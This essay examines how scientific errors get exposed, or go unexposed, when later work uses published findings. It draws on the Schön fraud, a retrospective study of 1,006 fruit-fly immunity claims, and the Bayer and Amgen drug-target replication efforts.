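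A failed experiment makes some of its assumptions more suspect than others. Suppose a laboratory is 90% confident in a published finding, and its experiment is certain to fail if the finding is false. If the technique works 95% of the time when the finding is true, a single failure should raise the laboratory's probability that the finding is false from 10% to 69%. If the technique works only half the time when the finding is true, the same failure should raise it to just 18%. In the second case, the laboratory would be right to suspect its own work first. Further failures would add to the evidence against the finding, but less than they seem to if the same inexperienced person ran every attempt.

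Many of the *Science* editors whom Peterson and Panofsky interviewed reason like the second laboratory. An immunologist was often unwilling to count a failure against a paper because "it can be just because your postdoc working on it is not good enough". A materials scientist said that the original group might have had much more sophisticated instruments. A neuropathologist thought it naive to assume that a failed replication undermines the original claim, since laboratories can get completely different results from a complex system for unknown reasons. Peterson and Panofsky say such fields have high *task uncertainty*, a term from the sociologist Richard Whitley. Experiments there depend on variables that scientists can't control, or on skills and equipment that differ between laboratories.

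Task uncertainty can also lead to what the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. If two laboratories disagree about whether an effect exists, each can say that the other did the experiment badly. To judge who did it properly, one would have to know what result a proper experiment gives, which is the question in dispute. Another materials scientist complained to Peterson and Panofsky that researchers in his field can exploit this by reporting extraordinary properties and later saying they had a "magic batch" that they can't make again.

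### Schön's transistors

Jan Hendrik Schön was a young physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of Lucent Technologies in New Jersey. Between about 1998 and 2002 he became famous for experiments with organic materials. Times Higher Education's *For whom the Bell tolls?* counted 74 papers by him in two and a half years, 15 of them in *Nature* and *Science*.

Much of this work used a field-effect transistor. Schön covered an organic crystal with a thin insulating layer of aluminium oxide and put an electrode on top, so that a voltage on the electrode changed the amount of charge at the crystal's surface. He reported that with enough charge, some unlikely materials became superconductors, which carry current without resistance. He also reported making a transistor out of a single molecule.

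Scientists in at least a dozen laboratories tried to build on these results, and according to Times Higher Education many tried to reproduce them, particularly in Japan and the US. At Delft, according to the university's newspaper Delta, Jeong-O Lee spent six months trying and failing to reproduce the molecular devices that Schön described in September 2001, and a group at IBM also concluded that such devices were unreliable. At Oxford, John Singleton could not obtain one of the Bell Labs devices to test. *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (Physics Today, 2002) reported physicists' growing frustration that no team had been able to reproduce the work on organic crystals and thin films.

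People tried to use the findings and visibly failed, but most did not conclude that the findings were false. According to Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight*, physicists took the failures as evidence of how good the Bell Labs team was. They saw Christian Kloc as a grower of exceptionally pure crystals, Schön as an ingenious experimenter, and their senior colleague Bertram Batlogg as one of the most eminent physicists in the field.

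This mistake was reasonable. Schön had made the crucial oxide layers on a machine at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had done his doctorate, and nobody else seemed able to match them. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) gives an estimate that the layer would have to withstand about 80 million volts per centimetre for the reported superconductivity to appear. Arthur Ramirez's group at Los Alamos, which was trying to reproduce the results, had reached about 15 million before its insulation failed, so it had not tested what happens to the crystal at 80 million. The group had learned only that it couldn't make the oxide, as one would expect if Schön was unusually skilled.

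Schön's downfall began with his published figures. Two of his colleagues at Bell Labs, Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo, were comparing his work with their own for a patent application when they noticed duplicated data. In the spring of 2002, researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that figures in a *Nature* paper and a *Science* paper looked very similar, although they described different materials. Even the random noise at both ends of the curves was the same. Schön said he had mixed up the figures, and he published a correction. But Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise in a third paper, about a third material. He and Sohn later found more duplicates, which brought the number of suspect papers to six.

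Bell Labs appointed a committee of five under the physicist Malcolm Beasley. By 20 June 2002 the allegations covered 25 papers with 20 coauthors, and the committee chose 24 of the allegations to examine in detail. Its *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) found misconduct in 16 of them, and Bell Labs fired Schön at once. Some of the evidence was simple. In a figure showing how the electrical resistance of the plastic polythiophene changed with temperature at different levels of charge, one curve was another multiplied by 3.96, except at one point. In a paper on carbon-60, Schön had replaced part of a measured curve with a mathematical function because he "felt that a smoother curve would look much better".

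The Beasley committee said it could neither confirm nor refute Schön's claims directly, because he had deleted almost all his raw data, no working device survived, no colleague had witnessed the most important results, and the Konstanz machine no longer produced the remarkable oxide. Schön still maintained that he had observed the effects.

### Whether use exposed him

One physicist told Peterson and Panofsky that Schön could not have escaped, because "you cannot survive when the whole world is trying to reproduce you". This is probably true in the long run. Failed attempts to reproduce his results made physicists uneasy about the work, and may well have made them more willing to believe that the duplicated figures were not an accident. Hsu and Loo were also using one of his papers in a sense, but they were comparing it with their own paper, not basing an experiment on it.

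But the failures had not exposed Schön after two years, and they didn't start the inquiry. Bell Labs managers had heard of problems with his work in the autumn of 2001 and blamed them on sloppiness and poor record-keeping. When the figures came to light, Beasley stressed that his committee had to separate ordinary scientific criticism from claims of misconduct. Documentary evidence of copying decided the matter, and nobody could explain that evidence by Schön's superior skill.

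The formula gives a rough estimate of how unlikely use was to expose the findings. Suppose a dozen groups tried independently and none exposed them. If each group had a 22% chance of doing so, the probability that none would was only about 5%, so the true chance per group was probably below 22%. If as many as 100 groups tried, it was probably below about 3%. Even these limits are less secure than they look, because the groups shared an excuse for failing to reproduce the findings.

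Using a finding also tests only whether it is true, so a fabricated finding that happens to be correct will pass. Martin Blume, who was editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society's journals, suggested that someone who risks inventing spectacular results might be a "true believer" who hopes to get the credit when someone else confirms them. If Schön had guessed correctly about the superconductors, the success of researchers who used his results would have made his reputation.

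Retractions quickly followed the report. A reference article by EBSCO lists eight by *Science* in October 2002 and six by the *Physical Review* journals, and Bell Labs withdrew six patent applications. Semiconductor Digest's *Bell physicist found responsible for misconduct in nano research* (2002) called the affair the first case of scientific misconduct in the laboratory's 77-year history. The misconduct came to light because a few people looked closely at the graphs and a company paid for an investigation. Neither step depended on a failed attempt to reproduce a transistor.

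### Small replications inside ordinary experiments

Use may still expose more errors than the Schön affair suggests, because scientists also test earlier findings in ways that are much smaller and cheaper than rebuilding a transistor. In *A New Account of Replication in the Experimental Life Sciences*, the philosopher Stephan Guttinger (2019) argues that people who complain about the lack of replication overlook these tests. They usually blame the lack on career pressure, but he points out that the share of published replications in psychology rose slightly as that pressure grew. He argues instead that life scientists have less need for separate replication studies because their experimental controls already repeat earlier results. He calls these repetitions *micro-replications*.

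His example is a common experiment for testing whether two proteins bind. A biochemist attaches a molecular tag to protein X, mixes it with protein Y in a test tube, and adds tiny beads that stick to the tag. She then retrieves the beads, and if Y comes out with X, the two have probably bound.

The experiment can give a false result in two ways. Y might stick to the beads or the tag and not to X, so she includes a negative control, a sample with an empty tag and no X. If Y turns up just as strongly there, the apparent binding was false. X might also have been damaged during preparation and lost its ability to bind anything, so she includes a positive control, a protein already known to bind to X. If that protein binds and Y doesn't, she can trust the negative result.

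In exploratory work, any well-known binding partner can serve as the positive control. But suppose earlier papers reported that X contains a short sequence that binds to a certain class of proteins, and that Y belongs to this class. To test whether the sequence makes X and Y bind, the biochemist must first show that it works as reported, using another protein of the class under the same conditions. Her positive control then repeats part of a recent finding in a new laboratory. This takes little extra work because she needs the control anyway, and Guttinger thinks much life science research is guided by earlier findings in this way.

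If he's right, scientists run many more replications than a literature search would find, and the first link in the formula is stronger than it appears. Controls also make some failures easier to trace. Without them, a failure in a large experiment that depends on many earlier findings could have almost any cause, whereas a control checks one particular step. Scientists can see from a published paper whether the right controls are present, and are likely to ignore or repeat the work if they are not.

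How much this achieves is much less certain. Guttinger accepts that micro-replications probably don't cover all the findings in a field, that researchers sometimes choose an easy control that others have already tested many times, and that psychology probably has fewer micro-replications than biology. He describes this kind of experiment persuasively but doesn't count how often it happens, and he says further research has to establish how common and how powerful micro-replications are.

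When a positive control fails, the biochemist in Guttinger's account infers that protein X has become inactive, and she may run a further control to make sure that the first wasn't at fault. This is sensible, because damaged proteins are common, but it means that she assumes the earlier finding is right and would doubt it only after repeated failures. She is also unlikely to publish an experiment whose controls failed, so other scientists will mostly see the controls that worked. Micro-replications are therefore good at confirming true findings and at stopping a careful laboratory from building on a false one, but less good at alerting other scientists to the false finding.

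### Replicating to build and replicating to check

Peterson and Panofsky also think that critics undercount replication, and they distinguish two motives for it. In *diagnostic* replication, a scientist wants to know whether the original claim is true, so she copies the method faithfully and accepts whatever result she gets. In *integrative* replication, she wants the result for her own research and will change the method if that helps her get it. If she can't obtain a particular chemical, for instance, she'll try another. Dedicated replications are diagnostic, while the replication that happens in downstream use is integrative.

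Their interviews suggest that integrative replication is common and strictly diagnostic replication is rare. This partly reconciles Hull's confidence that using results tests them with the tiny share of replications in the published literature. An economist said that researchers often recalculate one another's results from public data but don't bother to tell him when they succeed. A geneticist said that people rarely repeat someone's work directly, but often do an experiment that "would notice if somebody else's work was likely incorrect".

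How reliably using a result exposes its errors depends on the field. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, told Peterson and Panofsky that they can check a proposed structure against chemical and sequence data, so an error is hard to hide. A cell biologist described an experiment that required him to film a living cell for an hour, take the glass slide off the microscope, stain it, and find the same cell again among thousands. He tried for about a year to get it to work. If someone else tried it for a week and failed, that wouldn't make people doubt the original paper.

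Results in condensed matter physics are supposed to be relatively easy to repeat. A physicist told Peterson and Panofsky that another group should be able to repeat any result within six months because the techniques are standard. Schön's work was an exception because it depended on one man, one machine in Konstanz and crystals from one exceptional grower, rather than on standard techniques. Task uncertainty can therefore vary between findings within a field, and a spectacular result may be especially likely to depend on equipment that nobody else has.

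Flexibility about method also makes a successful integrative replication weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a finding is false, but random variation gives each attempt a 5% chance of seeming to work. A laboratory that tries up to seven times, changing the method slightly each time and stopping at the first success, has about a 30% chance of getting one. It will then believe it has found the right conditions. A scientist who sets out to check the finding can avoid this by deciding on the method and the number of attempts in advance.

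Dedicated replication has its own problems. One geneticist's recent paper had taken five months of very specific work and a quarter of a million dollars, and he doubted that anyone would spend as much to repeat it. Anyone who did may lack the original team's skill, or may even want the replication to fail because that would be more interesting. Peterson and Panofsky argue that in uncertain fields a failed replication can lead to the same dispute about competence as a failed attempt to use the result. If so, replication projects would give the clearest answers in fields where scientists see the least need for them, and would meet the most resistance in biomedical and behavioural research.

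This is a reason to expect less from dedicated replication in such fields, but it doesn't make using a result a better substitute. A researcher who has changed the chemical, the cell line and the dose has even more possible explanations for a failure than one who copied the original method. She also has less reason to find out which explanation is right, because she can usually take her own project in another direction.

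## What later work did with 1,006 claims about fruit-fly immunity

The ammonia and transistor cases show how use can expose an error, but not how often it does, because people remember such cases for how they turned out. Counting how often it happens requires starting from everything a field published, including findings nobody has mentioned since. The ReproSci project at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, has come closest to this. Its researchers identified 1,006 major claims in 400 articles, published between 1959 and 2011, on how fruit flies fight bacteria and fungi, and looked up what later publications reported about them. *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreproducibility* (Lemaitre, Popelka and colleagues, 2026) presents the results.

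Fly immunity is about as well suited to self-correction as any field in biology. It has produced roughly two thousand articles, few enough for one laboratory to know most of them. Researchers can disable a gene and see what happens to the fly, they share their mutant strains freely, and they have little commercial interest in the answer. If building on earlier work reliably exposes errors anywhere in biology, it should do so here. Researchers in fields with messier experiments probably catch a smaller share of errors.

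### How the project judged a claim

Hannah Westlake read each article, wrote down its claims and compared them with earlier, contemporary and later publications. Bruno Lemaitre, who heads the laboratory, reviewed her judgements. *Fly immunity*, by Westlake, David and colleagues, defines the categories on the project's public website. A claim is *verified* if later results directly support it, *challenged* if they directly contradict it, and *mixed* if published evidence both supports and contradicts it. A typical *partially verified* claim is that flies without the Relish gene are very susceptible to bacteria and fungi, which turned out to be true mainly for one large group of bacteria. A claim is *unchallenged* if no other published data significantly support or contradict it.

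The project asked whether each claim was true, whatever method later researchers had used, so its standard was conceptual rather than direct replication. The distinction mattered for a 2005 article's claim that a gene called wntD restrains part of the fly's immune response. In its own experiments, the project got the same result with the original mutant strain but not with flies that carried a different mutation in the same gene. A direct replication with the original strain would therefore have confirmed the claim, but the project's companion paper, *Reproducibility of Scientific Claims in Drosophila Immunity*, concludes that the effect probably came from some other genetic peculiarity of that strain.

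In July 2023 the project opened the website to other fly immunologists, who could comment on any judgement or supply evidence against it.

### What the literature had settled

The project also ran experiments on 45 of the unchallenged claims. The table shows the classification before and after these experiments, with some counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
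|---|---|---|
| Verified | 603 (60%) | 610 (61%) |
| Challenged | 31 (3%) | 69 (7%) |
| Partially verified or mixed | 87 (9%) | 87 (9%) |
| Unchallenged | 285 (28%) | 240 (24%) |

Independent laboratories had confirmed about 559 of the verified claims. For another 44 or so, the only support came from the original laboratory. So more than half of the 1,006 claims had received independent support, which is good evidence for David Hull's view that scientists test results by using them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the project did not map each claim to the studies that followed it, and some of those studies may have been dedicated replications. But Lemaitre and his colleagues say many of the older claims are now common knowledge, which laboratories confirm routinely.

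Later work also corrected some important errors, including one case in which all four links held. In 2000 researchers reported that LPS, a molecule from the outer membrane of certain bacteria, switches on one of the fly's main immune pathways. Within about four years, other groups had tested highly purified components of the bacterial cell wall and found that peptidoglycan, not LPS, was responsible. The commercial LPS had contained some peptidoglycan, much as Ostwald's iron had contained nitride.

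Claims were tested more often when more researchers were working on the same subject. Lemaitre and colleagues found the most verified claims and the fewest unchallenged ones among articles from 1992 to 2001, when many researchers were working on a narrow set of questions. Afterwards, researchers took up new questions faster than their numbers grew, and more claims went without follow-up. Another possible explanation for this pattern is that the early researchers found the large effects, which are easy to confirm, and left the subtle ones for later.

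### Forty-five experiments

Nine laboratories tested 45 of the unchallenged claims, and 38 failed. This 84% failure rate is weak evidence about the other 240, because the project did not choose the 45 at random. It picked 31 because they looked suspicious and 14 because they were easy to test. All 31 suspicious claims failed, as did 7 of the 14 chosen for ease of testing.

The revised version of *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* gives the reasons for suspecting these claims. Some had already failed in Lemaitre's own laboratory. Others were in dispute at scientific meetings, or had appeared in a high-ranking journal without any follow-up. So for at least some of them, people had tried to use the finding, failed, and come to doubt it, but the last of the four links broke because they published nothing.

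This is the organic self-correction that the *Science* editors described to Peterson and Panofsky. Westlake and colleagues write that when researchers know a claim is wrong, they contradict it discreetly, discuss it informally or ignore it, so newcomers to the field may waste time building on it.

The seven failures among the easy claims are in some ways more worrying, since nobody had flagged these claims as doubtful. Perhaps nobody had ever used them, or perhaps people had used them and blamed the failure on something else. The project's data don't show which. Fourteen tests are also too few to give a precise failure rate. If the 14 had been a random sample, 7 failures would be compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%. Even that range is too narrow, because claims from the same article often fail together. In the 345 articles with complete data, the 60 challenged claims came from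 only 43 articles.

### The share of errors that the literature exposed

If we count every challenged claim as false, the literature had exposed 31 of 69 known errors, or 45%. In about five of these cases, the original authors published the contradiction themselves. All the claims had been in print for around 14 years or more.

The 45% depends on how many experiments the project ran. If it had run none, the literature would have exposed 100% of the known errors, and each claim that failed the project's tests lowered that share. Estimating the share of all errors, including unknown ones, requires guessing how many of the remaining 240 claims are false. The table below illustrates how much this guess matters.

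| Assumed share of the 240 claims that are false | Total number of false claims | Share exposed by the literature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 45% |
| 10% | 93 | 33% |
| 25% | 129 | 24% |
| 50% | 189 | 16% |

The last row applies the failure rate of the easy claims to all 240, which is probably too pessimistic. Lemaitre and his colleagues judged 111 of the 240 consistent with what is now known about fly immunity and 22 inconsistent, and could not classify the other 107. If the consistent claims are true, the inconsistent ones are false, and half of the unclassified ones are false, then about 75 of the 240 are false. Errors would then make up about 14% of all the claims in the field, and the literature would have exposed roughly a fifth of those errors.

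All these figures assume that every verified claim is true. If 5% of the 603 claims verified in the literature were false, there would be 30 more unexposed errors, and the share of errors exposed would fall from about 21% to 18%.

Both sides of the argument about self-correction can use these results. Readers can be fairly confident in a typical claim about fly immunity, since by the project's own estimate at least 80% are verified or likely to be true. They have much less reason to be confident that a false claim will be found out. A field's literature can be reliable mainly because careful experiments got most claims right in the first place, even if the field is poor at catching mistakes.

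A defender of the thesis might be right that many of the unexposed errors among the 240 didn't matter, since nobody followed them up. That's hard to believe of the 31 suspicious claims, because 26 of them had appeared in prominent journals, where students and researchers from other fields are most likely to find them. An unexposed error can also have many readers. One article, with more than 600 citations, claimed that an enzyme called Duox protects the fly's gut by producing chemicals that kill bacteria. The project classed this claim as challenged, although it regards the exact role of Duox as unsettled.

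### Prestigious journals and universities

Lemaitre and his colleagues also looked for features that predict which claims fail. In their main statistical model, claims from top-50 universities had almost four times the odds of being challenged that claims from institutions outside the ranking had (plausible range 1.5 to 9.3). Claims in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, which they call trophy journals, had about 1.75 times the odds of claims in low-impact journals, but there may be no difference (plausible range 0.6 to 4.9).

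Lemaitre and colleagues suggest several reasons why prominent claims might fail more often. Research at the frontier is uncertain, and the rewards of publishing in a famous journal tempt people to take shortcuts. They also think editors and reviewers may trust work from prestigious institutions too readily.

But prominent claims might be challenged more often just because more people use them. If 10% of claims were false in both famous and obscure journals, and researchers exposed 60% of the errors in famous journals but only 20% of those in obscure ones, then 6% of claims in famous journals would be challenged, compared with 2% in obscure ones. The data give this explanation some support, since claims in high-impact and trophy journals were less likely to be unchallenged.

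The reply in the revised version is that the gap remains when the unchallenged claims are left out. Of the remaining claims, about 16% in trophy journals were challenged, compared with 9% in high-impact journals and 8% in low-impact ones. This deals with the claims that nobody tested, but the count still includes the 38 claims that failed in the project's own experiments. The project had chosen some of those because they came from high-ranking journals, so its choice of what to test may explain part of the pattern.

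At a reviewer's request, the team reran the model using only what the literature had shown before the experiments. The odds for trophy journals fell to 1.11 times those of low-impact journals, and the odds for top-50 universities fell to 1.44 times those of unranked institutions. Both estimates had wide ranges that included no difference. Only 28 challenged claims remained in this analysis, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the result means the evidence against prestigious institutions rests largely on claims the project selected. It appears in the supplement, and the reviewer complained that a casual reader of the paper would never learn of it.

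EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400 biological cold cases* says the problem occurred most often with researchers who came from outside the field or whose involvement was exploratory or opportunistic. The data don't support a claim that strong. Claims by laboratory heads who worked on fly immunity only briefly were challenged 8.2% of the time, compared with 6.1% for those who stayed, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

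The two groups differed much more clearly in follow-up. About 32% of the claims by short-term visitors were unchallenged, compared with 19% for those who stayed, and the gap persisted after adjustment for other factors. A scientist who stays in a field will often build on her own findings, and her students may carry them to new laboratories. When she leaves, a false finding loses some of the people most likely to use it, which weakens the first of the four links.

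### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* published the reviews along with both papers. One reviewer noted that about 84% of the claims with any published follow-up had been verified, while only 16% of the claims that the project tested itself had passed. Much of this gap exists because the team chose suspicious claims to test. But the reviewer suggested that published follow-ups may also confirm earlier findings too often, because researchers tend to get the results they expect and journals may prefer results that agree with earlier ones. The team added this possibility to the paper but maintained that most verified claims are solid.

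Over several years, different studies reported that a gene called eiger affects how flies survive infections. In 2020, researchers discovered that widely used eiger mutants also lacked a working copy of a second immune gene, NimC1, so studies that used these flies could confirm one another while sharing the same flaw. When the project tested flies with only the eiger mutation, it confirmed the gene's reported role in the darkening reaction around wounds and microbes, but not several of the reported effects on survival.

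Another reviewer objected that the study judged the literature by treating the literature itself as the truth, and described it as an expert assessment more than a set of independent replications. The team answered that it had not taken publications at face value, and pointed to its verdict on the much-cited Duox claim. This is a fair answer, but it means the findings depend on the experts' judgement. Two people made the judgements, they kept no record of how often they disagreed, and they had not registered an analysis plan in advance. Lemaitre also co-authored 44 of the 400 articles.

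The team defended its judgements by saying that its papers had been public for more than six months and that comments from other scientists had changed the status of only three claims. This defence is close to Peirce's pooh-pooh argument, because the team also reports that many laboratory heads were reluctant to take part or had no interest in testing such old claims.

Reviewers criticized the experiments in more detail. One reviewer of the companion paper said that the tests generally used small samples and often lacked statistical analysis, which is a serious weakness when nearly all the conclusions are negative. The same reviewer thought the data from a test of a gene called hemese appeared to support the original claim. Another reviewer noticed that the project had disputed a claim the original authors never made. They had said that a protein called SR-CI helps the fly's cells bind to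 bacteria, but the project had tested whether it helps cells engulf them. The project later reported that the protein does promote binding.

Other tests were much better. A 2002 article had reported that a fly's own DNA sets off an immune response if the fly cannot break it down properly. The project found the response in the original mutant strain. But the response disappeared when the flies were bred to replace one chromosome, and it was absent from a separate mutant of the same gene. The same reviewer who criticized the small samples called this test a good model because it explained the original result as well as contradicting the claim.

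O'Grady (2025), in *Majority of fruit fly immunity studies can be replicated, huge analysis finds*, also noted that the updated methods sometimes differed from the original experiments. A failure with a new method can mean that the claim was false, that it was true only under the original conditions, or that the new test was too weak to detect the effect. If ten of the 38 failures were due to weak tests, there would be 59 known errors instead of 69, and the literature would have exposed 53% of them instead of 45%.

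The reviewer who compared the 84% with the 16% also said that testing a systematic sample of the claims, including the verified ones, would settle the matter. Testing 50 randomly chosen claims from the 240 unchallenged ones would be enough to estimate their failure rate to within about 13 percentage points. Testing a random sample of the verified claims would show how often the literature had confirmed something false.

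## Drug companies that tried to build on academic findings

Drug companies have far more money at stake in whether a claim is true than researchers who study fly immunity do. Many drug projects start from a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease, and companies often learn of targets from academic papers. Developing a drug for a target can cost hundreds of millions of euros, and if the paper was wrong, the drug will probably not help patients. Phase II trials are usually the first real test of whether a drug works. Around 2010, only 18% of new drug projects succeeded in these trials, down from 28% a few years earlier. The most common reason for failure was that the drug wasn't effective enough.

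Most companies repeat the important experiments themselves before investing heavily, as BASF did with Ostwald's ammonia experiment. An academic can often work around a result that fails, but a company needs the particular result it is paying for and will usually stop if it doesn't get it. A company can also mistakenly give up on a true finding that is merely hard to use.

### Bayer's 67 projects

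In 2011 the German company Bayer published a survey of its own projects. It sent a questionnaire to the scientists who had looked for drug targets in cancer, women's health and cardiovascular disease over the previous four years. The questions covered which published data each project had relied on, what Bayer's own experiments had found, how the two compared, and what happened to the project. Twenty-three laboratory heads replied about 67 projects, 47 of them on cancer.

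The published data completely matched Bayer's own in only about 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, inconsistencies either made validation take much longer or, more often, led Bayer to end the project. The work on a single target sometimes took the equivalent of three or four people working full-time for six to twelve months.

Bayer found no significant correlation between whether the data held up and the prestige of the journal, the number of papers on the target, or the number of independent groups that had written them. The last result is surprising, since the fruit-fly project treated independent support as its main evidence that a claim was true. Perhaps the groups shared a bias, or perhaps journals published only the groups that got the expected result, as in Romero and Sprenger's simulations. But 67 projects are too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from independent support.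 If half the targets had support from several groups and half from only one, and the true rates of agreement were 35% and 15%, a sample of this size would miss the difference about half the time.

The survey also relied on laboratory heads to judge their own results, which nobody outside Bayer could check. Bayer acknowledged that other laboratories might fail to reproduce its experiments too, and said it wasn't claiming that its own data were right and everyone else's were false.

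### Amgen's 53 papers

The American biotechnology company Amgen had even less success. Begley (2014), in *The Industry Experience Attempting to Validate Published Data*, a set of slides for President Obama's science advisers, reports that between 2002 and 2012 the company tried to reproduce 53 landmark papers and succeeded with 6 (11%). Glenn Begley, Amgen's former head of blood and cancer research, and the cancer surgeon Lee Ellis had first published the result in *Nature* in 2012.

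Amgen deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, so the 11% can't be applied to cancer research in general. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who criticized the *Nature* article at length on Science-Based Medicine, thought Begley and Ellis should not have been shocked. Famous journals look for surprising results, which are more likely to be wrong.

The 47 failures also don't show that all 47 findings were false. In some cases, according to Begley, the original investigators could not reproduce the data in their own laboratory with their own materials. That is strong evidence against a paper, because a lack of skill at Amgen can't explain the failure. In other cases Amgen reproduced the specific data but not the general finding, so the result could have been real but only under narrow conditions. Some authors had published a single experiment that wasn't representative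 of what they had seen. Begley didn't say how many papers had each kind of problem.

Gorski objected to the standard Begley and Ellis used. They counted a paper as not reproduced if its findings were not "sufficiently robust to drive a drug-development programme", and Amgen tested findings in additional models, meaning other cell lines or animals. This standard makes sense for a company, which has no use for a drug that works in only one cell line, but a finding can fail it and still be true in the cells originally used. Bayer's survey partly answers this objection. Its scientists sometimes copied the published method exactly and sometimes adapted it, and changes in the model did not explain the failures. Findings that held up tended to do so in other models too, and some of the others failed even when Bayer followed the original procedure exactly.

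Amgen's scientists may also have done some experiments badly. Gorski recalls that in the late 1990s several laboratories, including the one where he worked, had trouble reproducing Judah Folkman's work on substances that stop tumours from growing blood vessels. Folkman gave materials and advice to anyone who asked, and sent one of his postdocs to help. Gorski's laboratory eventually learned that part of the problem was its own peptide, a small protein-like molecule that easily lost its shape. If the laboratory had given up early, it might have wrongly concluded that Folkman's work was irreproducible.

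None of these objections can be settled for Amgen's papers, because Begley and Ellis didn't list the papers or describe the experiments in much detail. Gorski pointed out that this was ironic, since their article complained about irreproducible research.

### Failures that stayed inside the company

Both companies used the findings, saw them fail, and worked hard to find out why. When Amgen's team of about 100 scientists couldn't confirm a result, it contacted the authors. Some lent antibodies and other materials, and some let Amgen repeat the experiment under their direction, which made it much easier to trace the failure to the finding. But Begley says that investigators often required a confidentiality agreement in exchange. According to a news report that Gorski quotes, some of these agreements barred Amgen from disclosing data that contradicted the original paper, and Begley told the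 reporter that the world will never know which 47 papers failed. Amgen thus gave up the fourth link, making the failure public, to get the help it needed for the third.

Gorski asked why Begley and Ellis hadn't at least named the papers that no agreement covered. He suspected that they or the editors of *Nature* feared being sued. Bayer didn't list its failures either, and as far as it knew, nobody had retracted or even suspected any of the papers its projects had relied on.

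The two companies published their overall replication rates, which gave everyone reason to be careful with new drug targets. But a laboratory deciding whether to work on a particular protein couldn't tell from a rate of 11% or 25% whether the finding about that protein had failed to replicate. If ten companies each spent one and a half person-years testing the same false finding, the first could have saved the others a total of 13.5 person-years by publishing its result.

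The formula from the ammonia case shows how much secrecy reduces the chance that a company exposes an error. Suppose a false finding fails visibly in 90% of companies' attempts to use it, and the companies trace 80% of these failures to the finding but make only one in twenty of the traced failures public. The chance that one company exposes the error is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 4%. An academic laboratory that notices half of its failures, traces 40% of those to the finding and reports one in five of the traced failures has about the same chance.

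Begley says that some of the papers gave rise to a whole field with hundreds of further publications, and that doctors began clinical studies based on the findings. Gorski quotes the *Nature* article's explanation that the later papers expanded on the original observation but "did not actually seek to confirm or falsify its fundamental basis". If this is right, it's a serious problem for David Hull's view that an error in one place will soon cause trouble elsewhere, because hundreds of papers had used these findings without exposing them. Gorski was annoyed that Begley and Ellis didn't name any of these fields, so nobody can check whether the later papers really didn't test the original claim. Some researchers may have tested it and found that it held in their own cells.

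### Amgen publishes three of its failures

In February 2016 Amgen made public some of its failed attempts to replicate findings. Its head of research, Alexander Kamb, and Bruce Alberts, a former editor-in-chief of *Science*, started a channel for replication studies on F1000Research, a platform where reviewers assess papers openly after publication. Amgen contributed the first three papers. In *Publishing confirming and non-confirming data*, Alberts and Kamb (2016) wrote that science is "at its core self-correcting" but that the process needs improvement, and that companies could help by publishing their attempts to validate findings. Kamb had said in a *Nature* news report that publishing such failures through ordinary peer review took too much time and effort.

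F1000Research's *Preclinical Reproducibility and Robustness* channel requires contributors to provide their full methods and data, which Begley and Ellis had not done. The original authors can reply in signed comments or in their own article.

In 2012 Gary Landreth and his colleagues reported that the cancer drug bexarotene lowered levels of amyloid-beta, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, in the brains of mice. When Amgen reported that it could not reproduce this, Landreth objected almost immediately in a comment on Alzforum's *Truth Will Out*, an article about the new channel. He wrote that Amgen had used ordinary rats, whereas his mice carried genes that made them overproduce amyloid-beta. Amgen had also given the drug in dissolved form, while he had used tiny particles suspended in water, and the body handles these very differently. He cited a review of six attempts to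 repeat this part of his work. By his account, the studies that used the particles had succeeded and those that used the dissolved drug had failed.

Landreth was defending his own paper, but his objections are specific, and other scientists can check them because Amgen published what it did. If Amgen had kept the failure private, it might have gone on believing that the finding was false when it had only used the wrong form of the drug. Publishing a failure therefore also gives other people a chance to correct the company.

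Landreth's paper on bexarotene and Alzheimer's disease was almost certainly not among the 47 failures in the *Nature* article. Those were cancer papers, and Landreth's had appeared online only about seven weeks before the article. So at least one of the three new papers probably didn't help identify the earlier failures.

Scientists told Alzforum that they liked the channel but weren't sure people would use it. Researchers had founded outlets for negative results more than a decade earlier, but few people had submitted anything. Alberts said that scientists get no credit for correcting the literature and "don't like to alienate powerful figures". Lawrence Rajendran, a researcher in Zurich, had spent two years revising a paper that challenged a high-profile finding, and *Nature* then rejected it. An easier place to publish would have helped him, but it doesn't give a company a reason to spend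 its scientists' time writing up a project it has already abandoned.

Publishing a failure may not change much anyway. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) tracked citations of 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that publishing a failed replication was associated with an average 14% decline in citations over 14 years. Some of the remaining citations may come from people discussing the failure, so belief in the findings could have fallen further than citations did. Still, many people seem to keep citing a finding after a failed replication is published.

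### An open check on cancer research

The Center for Open Science wanted evidence that anyone could examine, because neither company had named its papers or released its raw data (Mullard, 2017, *Cancer reproducibility project yields first results*). In 2013 the center launched the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* (Errington, Iorns and colleagues, 2014) describes the plan. The project team started with the 400 most-cited cancer papers from each of the years 2010 to 2012 in each of two databases, and ranked them by citations and online attention. They then worked down the list, skipping clinical trials and papers that needed equipment or samples that were very hard to obtain, until they had 50.

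The team would repeat the experiments that mattered most to each paper's conclusions, using the original materials where possible. Before collecting any data, it would ask the original authors for advice, send the plan to reviewers and publish it. Commercial laboratories and university service facilities would do most of the experiments, since they had less reason to want a particular result. If the team followed the plan, the journal *eLife* would publish the results, including failures. Some of the journal's reviewers doubted that such laboratories had the skills for innovative techniques, and Errington and colleagues agreed to drop any paper for which they couldn't find suitable expertise.

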